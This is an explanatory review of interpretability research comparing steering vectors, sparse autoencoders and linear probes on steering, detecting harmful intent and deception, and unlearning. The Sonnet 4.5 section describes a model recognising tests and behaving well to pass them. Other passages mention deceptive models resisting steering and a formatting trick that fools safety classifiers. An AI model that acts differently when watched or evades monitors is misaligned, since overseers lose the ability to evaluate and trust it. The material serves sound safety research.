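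Arad and colleagues replied that AxBench had amplified the wrong latents. People usually label a latent by the texts that activate it, which doesn't show what amplifying it does. One latent in their study responded to the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were finishing the phrase "primary school". Another, associated with hair, produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. To tell the two kinds apart, they amplified each latent once on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and checked whether words linked to it became more likely. The last row gives the scores when they kept only the latents that did best on this check.

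They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but selection accounts for only part of it. Their rerun without selection already scored well above AxBench's figures, perhaps because they drew different instructions or the rating model was inconsistent. Compared with that rerun, selection multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Selection also drops concepts whose latents fail the check, while the other methods had to handle every concept.

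In a second reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used better labels. They matched latents to the tags that users put on posts in Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and tuned the strength separately for each latent. On several forums, SAE steering then did about as well as AxBench's LoRA result, though still worse than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the prompting baseline a little unfair, since developers train chat models to follow prompts. They nevertheless describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model, more useful for research than for products.

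Researchers are still working on how to select latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour are often not the best ones for producing it. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), Khan, Channawar and colleagues used an SAE's weights alone to predict how hard a latent would be to steer with. The predictions were moderately accurate at best and got worse in the deeper layers. These results suggest that the original SAE score was too low, but they don't change which methods rank highest.

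### Gemini outgrows its vector

Google DeepMind also compared steering with prompting while trying to make Gemini more truthful. Panickssery's method of subtracting averages had done well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that it didn't carry over to Gemini 1.5. Turner, by then at DeepMind, and Mark Kurzeja instead trained a vector directly to favour correct answers over incorrect ones. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the vector raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 16 percentage points, compared with 4 points from putting the same 256 training questions into the prompt as examples. An internal client preferred the steered models to ones with a system prompt.

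After Google updated Gemini 1.5, the vector worked about as well as before, raising accuracy by 17.6 points to 92.6%. But the new model learned far more from examples in the prompt, which now brought accuracy to 95%, as did LoRA. The client also changed its preference, and the project ended. The first version of the model had been unusually poor at learning from examples, and the team later thought that noticing this earlier might have saved a lot of time.

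The vector's early results seemed to include a gain on HaluEval, a separate test of spotting made-up answers, until the team found that its copy of the data had the correct and incorrect labels reversed. Turner and Kurzeja also concluded that TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions were poor, and that the vector might have learned simple patterns in them instead of truthfulness. The same concerns apply to other gains on TruthfulQA, including the one Zou and colleagues reported.

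### Persona vectors

Later in 2025, researchers used steering vectors to check whether training had given a model a trait that nobody requested, a task for which prompting is a less obvious substitute. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes directions for character traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *Toward Steering LLM Personality* credits the work to Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and several other institutions.

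*Persona vectors* computes each vector in the usual way, as a difference between average activations, but uses a program to write the prompts. From a description of a trait, the program generates prompts that bring out the trait or its opposite. To check a vector, the team added it to a model's activations and read the output. The paper reports that two small open models then talked about unethical acts, flattered the user or invented facts, depending on the vector.

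Developers can subtract such a vector from a finished model or use it to keep a trait from emerging. They can also leave the model unchanged and measure how far its activations point along the vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists this monitoring among the main uses. Monitoring avoids the damage that Jørgensen and Hansen describe because it adds nothing to the activations. Used this way, the vector is in effect a linear probe. Testing the vector by adding it to the activations also provides evidence that the direction affects what the model does, which an ordinary probe lacks.

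### Hiding the test from Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known practical use came in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had dropped to 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When researchers made a vector for this awareness and subtracted it, the measured rate rose to about 8%.

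According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the researchers used SAE latents as well as contrasting prompts, such as one announcing a fictional scenario and one announcing a real one. Latents related to testing had become more active during the later stages of training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* adds that some of these internal signals appeared when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these signals, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, but the audit showed that a perfect score had overstated its alignment.

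Here steering had an advantage over prompting. A developer can tell a model that a scenario is real, but a model that suspects it is being tested has no reason to believe the developer. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* similarly argues that a deceptive model might ignore a request to be honest but could not as easily ignore a change to its activations.

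But the 8% may not all be behaviour the model had been hiding, because subtracting a vector can directly cause misbehaviour. The two prompts about fiction and reality differ in more than whether someone is testing the model, and one of the SAE latents Hua mentions concerned "AI safety" in general. A model with less of that signal might take less care even if it had never suspected a test. The drop in remarks about testing doesn't rule this out, since a disrupted model might comment less on its situation for other reasons. The DeepMind team presents the audit as a success for interpretability, but also says separating the effects of awareness from side effects is a core difficulty in such work.

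As a control, researchers can subtract unrelated vectors of the same length and measure how much misbehaviour that causes. If the rate were also near 8%, awareness would explain little of the change. Researchers can also train a model to behave differently during tests, as Hua and colleagues have done, so that they know in advance what successful steering should reveal. However, a habit created on purpose may be easier to remove than one that emerged during ordinary training.

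A longer-term worry is that models might also learn to notice steering. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* compares a steering vector to a drug whose effects a person can feel and try to resist. The analogy isn't experimental evidence, but it is relevant to the Sonnet audit, where steering helped because the model hadn't compensated for the missing signal.

The vector that worked best in the audit came from a single pair of prompts. SAE latents did not beat it, although researchers had hoped SAEs would find cleaner directions than simple subtraction could.

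## Sparse autoencoders: how they work and why the field invested in them

Probes and steering vectors require researchers to choose a concept before they start. SAEs learn their dictionaries without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each item represents. The method grew out of a theory about why single neurons are hard to interpret.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Each neuron in a layer contributes one number to the layer's activation. Many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, so this number often doesn't track a single concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

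The superposition hypothesis is that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, spread across several neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons could store three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart: cooking at (1, 0), law at (−0.5, 0.87) and football at (−0.5, −0.87). To read a concept, the network takes a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, as a linear probe does, with the concept's direction as the weights.

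| Concepts present | Activation | Cooking reading | Law reading | Football reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cooking and law | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only cooking is present, replacing the negative readings with zero gives exactly the right answer. When two concepts are present, the network still identifies both, but at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The scheme works only if concepts rarely occur together, which is plausible for language because most topics are absent from most sentences. It also makes single neurons hard to interpret, since the second neuron goes up for law and down for football.

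Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training can produce such arrangements. They trained tiny networks to store five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were usually present, the networks kept only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, and at 90% they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Layers in real networks have far more room, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

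They warned that it was very unclear how much of this applied to real networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also questioned the assumption that each concept is a single direction, and argued that relying on it would give only a partial understanding.

The cleanest remedy would have been to train models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried this, even forcing a layer to use one neuron at a time, but the neurons still mixed concepts. They used a small calculation to explain why. Suppose four kinds of text are equally common, each has its own correct next word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model gets that kind right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for two kinds, the model always guesses between two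 words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. The calculation also shows that a neuron can mix concepts without superposition. Bricken and colleagues turned to the other main option, leaving the model alone and untangling its activations afterwards.

### One activation through an SAE

An SAE has an encoder and a dictionary. The encoder takes an activation **x** and computes one number for each latent, or dictionary item:

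**z** = ReLU(**W** **x** + **b**)

**W** and **b** are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent also has a direction **d** in the dictionary. The SAE multiplies each direction by its latent's value and adds the results to get the reconstruction (leaving out a constant that it also adds):

**x̂** = z₁**d**₁ + z₂**d**₂ + … + zₘ**d**ₘ

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make this loss small:

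‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁

The term on the left is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activation and its reconstruction. The term on the right is λ times the sum of the latents' values, so it penalizes every active latent. The directions have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the latents tiny and the directions huge.

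Suppose an SAE has learned the three directions above, its encoder uses the same directions with a **b** of −0.2 for each latent, and λ is 0.4. For the activation (2, 0.2), the encoder computes 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 for the cooking latent. It computes −1 + 0.17 − 0.2 = −1.03 for law and −1.37 for football, and sets both to zero because they are negative. The table compares this output with two alternatives.

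| Cooking, law, football | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 0, 0 | (1.8, 0) | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 2, 0, 0 | (2, 0) | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 2.12, 0.23, 0 | (2, 0.2) | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The perfect reconstruction has the highest loss because it needs a second latent. Describing the input only as "this is about cooking" gives a lower loss, even though it ignores the 0.2. The output with the lowest loss also understates cooking, at 1.8 instead of 2. Researchers call this side effect of the penalty shrinkage, and much of the later engineering tried to remove it. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues used one part of the encoder to select latents and another to set their strength, and applied the penalty only to the selection.

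The encoder is deliberately simple, because finding the sparsest exact combination of directions is computationally hard and Bricken and colleagues worried that a more powerful algorithm might find concepts the model itself couldn't access. However, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a purely linear readout needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of concepts present at once, while slower sparse optimisation can work with a width proportional to that number.

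### The first dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues credit earlier work, including a report by Lee Sharkey and others, who had already tried SAEs on a one-layer language model. Cunningham and colleagues (2023) developed that line of research and found that the SAE's latents in a six-layer model were much easier to interpret than neurons.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons. They trained SAEs on 8 billion activations, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and concentrated on one with 4,096. One of its latents responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron responded to Arabic script in a similar way. An SAE trained on a second model, which differed from the first only in its random seed, had a closely matching latent.

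The team had picked that example because it was easy to check, so it also scored randomly chosen latents. One team member rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't even guess what it represented. The median latent scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

Human scoring is slow, so the team also automated it, following a method that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. Claude read pieces of text that activated a latent and wrote an explanation of it. Claude then used only that explanation to predict how active the latent would be on new text, and the score measured how well the predictions matched its actual activity. In a related test, Claude guessed from the explanation which words a latent or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons,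 where chance was 50%.

In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team judged automated scoring useful but warned of systematic biases. Smith and colleagues later described one that comes from averaging scores across latents. If 99 latents are clear but rarely active, and one vague latent is active on half of all tokens, the average score is excellent even though the vague latent accounts for much of the autoencoder's activity. They therefore also weighted scores by how often each latent was active.

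A readable latent could still be irrelevant to the model. To check how much the dictionary captured, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the model's predictions worsened. The main SAE preserved 79% of the layer's contribution, and the largest preserved 94.5%. They said the question they were least able to answer was how much of the layer they had explained.

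### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

A one-layer model is much simpler than a commercial chatbot, and many people doubted that the method would scale. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the network. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token.

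Some latents were surprisingly abstract. One responded to division by zero and to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the team increased its activation on correct code, Claude produced an error message for a bug that didn't exist. When they reduced it on faulty code, Claude predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. The famous Golden Gate latent came from the same project.

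The team reported several limitations. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Claude could name every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them. Rarer concepts needed bigger dictionaries, and the team estimated that finding a latent for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take roughly a billion working latents. They expected that finding every concept in every layer with the methods of the time would take much more computing power than training Claude had.

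Other laboratories scaled up SAEs in the same year. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4. It kept a fixed number of the largest latents and set the others to zero, instead of penalizing active latents. When its reconstructions replaced GPT-4's own activations, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provided more than 400 SAEs for the company's open Gemma 2 models, so outside researchers no longer had to train their own. Smith and colleagues later pointed out that Gemma Scope's SAEs for chat models were trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on the models' own answers.

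### A complete list, a better detector or a rough guide

Researchers built these dictionaries for different purposes, so a result that was discouraging for one purpose could be good enough for another.

The most ambitious hope was a complete list of a model's concepts. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive people, and thought listing every concept would be a large step towards showing that it had no machinery for deception. A list might also expose dangers nobody had thought to test for. The missing boroughs are a serious problem for making such a list, and so is the way latents split as dictionaries grow. The smallest SAE trained on Sonnet had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, so it isn't obvious what a complete list would contain. A missing latent also doesn't prove that the concept is missing.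 Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are together enough to specify New York City. A model could in principle represent a dangerous idea the same way, through harmless-looking latents.

A more modest hope was that SAEs would improve detection and steering, which require only a few good latents. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, it falsely replied that it had. Turning up a latent for internal conflict, or one for honesty, made it reveal the word and explain that it couldn't forget. The team argued that training an SAE takes a lot of work once but then provides millions of directions, while each new probe needs its own dataset. They also built directions by subtracting activations from the same few examples they had used to find the latents, but these directions mostly failed to steer the model, even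 where latents worked. However, a handful of examples is a hard test for that simpler method, and the team said it was unclear whether the advantage would matter in practice.

SAEs could also serve as a rough guide for exploration. A researcher investigating strange behaviour can look at which latents are active for ideas to test by other means. Templeton and colleagues hadn't expected to find the internal conflict latent in their experiment, so they might never have trained a probe for it. An incomplete dictionary is acceptable for this purpose. When tracing how a model produces an answer, researchers can keep the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct as a separate error term, a method agarriga credits to Sam Marks. If the error term matters for the answer, they know the dictionary has missed something. Smith and colleagues cite work by Marks and others as an example of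 the exploratory debugging that still interested them in 2025.

Exploration alone would hardly have justified the field's large investment in SAEs. Smith and colleagues wrote that the investment made most sense if SAEs might transform the rest of interpretability. The 2023 results made that seem possible. Bricken and colleagues thought much of mechanistic interpretability would now depend on a difficult engineering and scaling problem, of the kind AI companies are good at solving. By its 2024 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made scaling SAEs and studying their basic science its two main goals.

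### Why the scores said little about usefulness

Bricken and colleagues spent a long time looking for a single measure of SAE quality to optimize but found nothing satisfactory. Researchers settled on two measures that were easy to compute: how many latents an SAE used per token, and how well the model performed when the SAE's reconstructions replaced its original activations. Using more latents almost always improves reconstruction, so researchers counted a new design as progress if it reconstructed activations more accurately with the same number of latents per token.

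These measures give little weight to rare concepts. If an SAE misses a concept that appears on one token in a million, the average error barely changes, yet a plan to deceive might be that rare. An SAE can also reconstruct an activation well with latents that people can't interpret. Templeton and colleagues tried a different penalty that improved their standard measures but made the latents harder to interpret, and they didn't know why. Sparsity could also mislead researchers about the quality of a dictionary. Google DeepMind's team kept the dictionaries from trained SAEs, discarded the encoders and calculated the best latent values directly. The dictionaries from less sparse SAEs were better, even when the new calculation could use only a few latents.

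Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledged that an SAE could score well on both measures and still not be useful, and that the field had no agreed way to test latents on downstream tasks. Instead, they asked people experienced with SAEs whether latents from the old and new designs were interpretable, and scored the answers "no", "maybe" and "yes" as 0, 1 and 2. The new design needed about half as many latents for a similar reconstruction. Its latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, a difference that could have been due to chance.

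## Sparse autoencoders tested against simple baselines

From late 2024, researchers who had worked on SAEs began testing them on downstream tasks, and many reported disappointing results. In one of the most detailed tests, from March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained classifiers to recognise harmful requests and then checked how well they worked on unfamiliar kinds of requests.

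### The harmful-intent experiment

An ordinary linear probe is dense: it puts a weight on every entry of the activation. With thousands of weights, it can learn accidental features of the training examples as well as the concept. A sparse probe uses only a few SAE latents. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that a good SAE would have a latent or a small group of latents for each. A probe limited to those latents would then have less room to learn accidental features. The team therefore thought SAE probes might beat dense ones on new kinds of prompts, but didn't expect them to do so on familiar ones.

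The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a collection for testing safety, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. After adding jailbreaks and harmless rewordings, the team had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test. A request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to answer it, so a probe couldn't succeed just by predicting refusals. All the probes used activations from layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter chat version of Gemma 2.

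The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of harmful prompts that a probe catches against the share of harmless prompts it flags by mistake, at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores lower in only one of the nine pairs (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

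| Probe | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, on the activation | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| One SAE latent | Could not fit even the training data | Worse than dense, though close in a few cases |
| About 20 SAE latents | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than dense |
| Dense, on the SAE's reconstruction | Within 0.003 of the first row | 0.04 to 0.05 below the first row |

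The sparse probes did well on familiar prompts but lost accuracy on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, but generally not all of it.

The team suspected that its SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had never been trained on the chat model's answers. It retrained some SAEs from scratch on conversations and finetuned others. The two approaches helped about equally, but finetuning closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. The team also added the probe's training prompts to the finetuning data and reset some latents so that they could learn new concepts. Neither change made a detectable difference, though the measurements were noisy.

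The probe on the reconstruction could use every entry, so a limit on the number of latents can't explain its lower score. The SAE must have discarded some of the relevant information. The drop from 0.999 to about 0.95 means that the probe puts about 50 pairs in a thousand in the wrong order instead of one.

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE wouldn't isolate it. The SAE may also have learned the right concepts badly or missed some of them. Or it may have had latents for the accidental features too, so that sparsity alone wouldn't make a probe use the real ones instead. They guessed that several of these were true. Only the first would be a fundamental problem with SAEs, and the experiment couldn't distinguish it from the others.

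SAEs also helped the team clean the data on which SAE probes later did worse than dense probes. One of the latents that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the team then found that only the harmless collection of prompts contained questions. It doubted that it would have noticed this with linear probes alone. If such differences had remained, the dense probe would presumably have learned them and generalised less well. The final scores are a fair comparison of the two kinds of probe on clean data, but they leave out some of the practical value of SAEs.

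### 113 tasks and a stronger baseline

Kantamneni and colleagues tried SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players or deciding whether a headline had appeared on the front page. They looked for conditions where dense probes would struggle. Some experiments had as few as two training examples, some had only 5% of examples in one class, and some had wrong labels for up to half the data. Others tested the probes on prompts that differed from the training data, for example in language.

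Anyone who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will sometimes beat the baselines by luck. To avoid this, the team imagined a practitioner who picks a method by its validation score before seeing the test score. The practitioner chose first from five standard methods, then from the same five plus SAE probes. With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner chose SAE probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, the practitioner chose them for up to 40 tasks but gained nothing on average. This method doesn't work when the labels are noisy or the test prompts differ in kind from the validation prompts, because validation scores are then a poor guide to test scores. In those cases the team compared one SAE probe directly with an ordinary linear probe, and the SAE probe did worse on average.

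A latent that seems easy to interpret can be narrower than its label. One latent responded to mentions of living rooms and had an AUROC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. On French translations of those sentences, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it wasn't active on the French phrase at all. Removing latents that seemed irrelevant helped on this task and one other, but the gains were far smaller than the losses from changing the test data.

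Anthropic had reported a more favourable result in October 2024. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained probes to detect requests related to biological weapons. SAE probes did about as well as probes on raw activations, or slightly better, on prompts written by an AI, but slightly worse on prompts written by people. Their clearest advantage was on prompts that had been encoded or translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, where the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw-activation probe 0.90. This SAE was trained on data in which biology was heavily overrepresented, and the probe could combine many latents. Either difference might explain why the probe worked on translated prompts when the living-room latent didn't.

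Bricken, Marcus and colleagues presented these results as preliminary. Their method took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread over many words. For the baseline, they did the same with each entry of the activation. Kantamneni and colleagues objected that this baseline is weak, because a single entry needn't mean anything by itself.

When the team's SAE probes read only the last token of the prompt, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of tasks. Using the highest values from the whole prompt raised this to 19.6%, but the baseline still read only the last token. When the team let the baseline learn which tokens to read, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. This is one of the cases behind the team's remark that early gains disappeared once it strengthened the baselines. It called the advantages reported in earlier work "illusory". That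 word is a little strong for the biology result, since the team couldn't rerun the experiment without Anthropic's data.

The same thing happened with finding errors in data. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent's predictions often differed from the labels and seemed to be correct. A majority vote of three language models rejected 25% of the labels in a sample. On those examples, the latent was more accurate than a linear probe, perhaps because it had never been trained on the wrong labels. But the team also found mislabelled sentences by inspecting cases where the linear probe's predictions differed from the labels.

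SAEs may still make this work easier. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that tools for reading latents already exist, and that a linear probe reveals only the most relevant pattern while an SAE can separate several. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues found a latent for academic formatting that their classifier associated with harmless requests. When they added text about abstracts and word limits to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE classifier and the one trained on raw activations classified almost all of them as harmless. An attack based on clues from the raw activations was much weaker.

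The 113 tasks don't cover every condition in which SAEs might help. All the main experiments used one layer, which the team chose because the baselines did best there. A concept might have a clean latent only at another layer. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, point out that earlier work had simulated scarce data by shrinking both classes equally or had used only mild imbalance. A developer looking for rare misbehaviour would more likely have a few bad examples and thousands of normal ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that, with one to ten bad examples, adding many normal ones raised the average AUROC of their five best probes by about 0.05 on both spam and dishonesty. This makes probes in general look more practical for rare misbehaviour, but it isn't evidence that SAEs have a particular advantage.

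Newer SAEs were not clearly better on this task either. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that could have been due to chance.

### Removing knowledge and detecting deception

SAEs might also help remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a task known as unlearning. If an SAE has latents for biology, researchers could suppress them and see exactly what they had changed. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested this on two small Gemma models with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the options, which left 172 of 1,273 for one model.

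One latent responded to natural selection and adaptation. The team used it on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. With the latent set to zero, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99. Setting it to about −20 made the model choose a wrong answer just as confidently, with very little damage to its predictions on ordinary text.

Suppressing knowledge on a wider range of topics required several latents at once. The team compared this with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which finetunes the model to disturb its activations on dangerous text. For a similar amount of unlearning, the SAE method harmed answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, though it seemed to harm predictions on ordinary web text less. It also left the knowledge in the model's weights, so it could protect only a model that users can't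 modify. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the method would succeed only if SAEs, or the way they are used, changed a great deal. Others have kept trying, in papers such as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026).

Detecting deception is closer to the original safety hopes for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). According to Smith and colleagues, the evaluation organisation Apollo Research also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes the deception probes of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues as strong, and often better than methods that use only a model's output.

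A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when its false-positive rate is kept low. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe that detects false statements by AI agents. With a threshold set to wrongly flag 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the cases. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Most comparisons between SAEs and linear probes rely on AUROC, so they show which method ranks examples better but not whether either is good enough to monitor millions of conversations.

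### Known and unknown concepts

All of these tests start from a concept the researchers can name. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that we should expect SAEs to lose to simple baselines on such tests. A linear probe learns from labels for the concept, while an SAE learns its dictionary without them. An SAE's reconstruction of an activation also can't contain more information about the concept than the activation itself. The same argument applies to AxBench, in which researchers named a topic and then steered a model towards it. Peng and colleagues think the advantage of SAEs is that they can list concepts nobody has thought to look for.

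This is a good reason not to judge SAEs as a whole by these tests, but it doesn't make the tests unfair. People who worked on SAEs chose the tasks, and they had explained in advance why a sparse probe might do better out of distribution or with little data. Some of the reasons for investing in SAEs also concerned known concepts, including harmful intent and deception. After the experiment, Smith and colleagues were less sure that even an ideal SAE should have won. That makes the result weaker evidence about the quality of their SAEs, but not about which method a developer should use.

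*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports that linear probes can also fail on new combinations of familiar concepts. The training data might pair concept A with B and B with C, for example, while the test data pairs A with C. When a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, a linear probe can fit the training data well and then fail badly on the new pair. The paper recommends improving sparse methods instead of abandoning them for probes. So although an AUROC of 0.999 on new jailbreaks is impressive, it doesn't show that linear probes will work under every kind of change.

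### Feature absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a reason why a latent with a clear meaning can miss obvious examples. In an SAE for a small Gemma 2 model, one latent was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short". Another latent, which responded to "short", encoded its first letter instead. They called this "feature absorption".

The penalty on active latents causes absorption. Suppose the direction (1, 0) stands for "starts with S" and (0, 1) for the word "short". Most words starting with S give the activation (1, 0), while "short" gives (1, 1). An ideal SAE has a latent for each direction, and both have the value 1 on "short". With λ = 0.4, the penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.80. A second SAE replaces the direction for "short" with (0.71, 0.71), which combines the two directions. On "short", its first latent is off and its second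 has the value 1.41. The reconstruction is just as accurate, but the penalty is 0.4 × 1.41 ≈ 0.57, so training favours the second SAE.

To confirm that this happened in the real model, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and removed the "short" latent. The model became much less likely to answer S. When they first removed the part of the latent that pointed along the "starts with S" direction, removing the rest made no significant difference. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. No SAE had first-letter latents as accurate as linear probes.

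Gaps in a first-letter latent are harmless, but a latent for deception could have similar gaps. If flattery had its own latent, the general deception latent might be inactive whenever a model deceived someone by flattering them. A label based on the texts that activate the general latent wouldn't reveal this gap.

Absorption may be a fixable fault in training. Smith and colleagues thought Matryoshka SAEs had made real progress on it. Their dictionaries are nested, and the smallest has to reconstruct the activation by itself, which encourages it to keep general concepts intact. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this and other designs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known concepts, some more specific versions of others. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the concepts best, but no design recovered them perfectly, and SAE probes still did poorly.

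Every concept in that test was a direction in the activations, so absent concepts can't explain the poor probing results. The results support the view that training is at least partly responsible, and they show that current SAEs fall short even when the theory behind them is true.

### Readable latents from random networks

Much of the early enthusiasm rested on how easily people and language models could interpret latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model had to have learned anything for its latents to get good interpretability scores. They replaced the weights of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters with random numbers and trained SAEs on the activations. They then scored the latents with an automated test much like the one Anthropic had used.

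The scores for random and trained networks were often similar in the larger models. They differed more in the smallest models, which fits Anthropic's earlier finding that the scores separated trained and random one-layer models well. As a control, the team gave each token a new random input every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. A random network apparently preserves enough of the structure of ordinary text for an SAE to find readable patterns in it.

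The patterns in trained networks were more interesting. Latents from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while latents from later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety, as one would expect if they tracked more abstract ideas. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they aren't claiming SAEs learn nothing from trained models. An earlier version of the paper had the more provocative title "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers", but the later title is about the failure of the scores.

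*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* applied a similar test to the SAE instead of the model, holding part of each SAE at or near random starting values and training the rest. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 for probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Calling them "random" somewhat overstates the result, because one version let each dictionary direction turn by up to 37 degrees from its starting point, which leaves considerable room to learn. In a separate test with known concepts of varying frequency, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the concepts, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Most of the concepts they missed were rare.

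### The damage to each hope

| Evidence | A complete list of concepts | Better detection and control | A rough guide for exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent | Some damage, as information was missing | Serious damage | Some support from the data cleaning |
| 113 tasks | Some damage, as a latent was tied to English | Serious damage | Little damage, though simpler methods also worked |
| Unlearning | Little bearing | Damage, on two small models | Little bearing |
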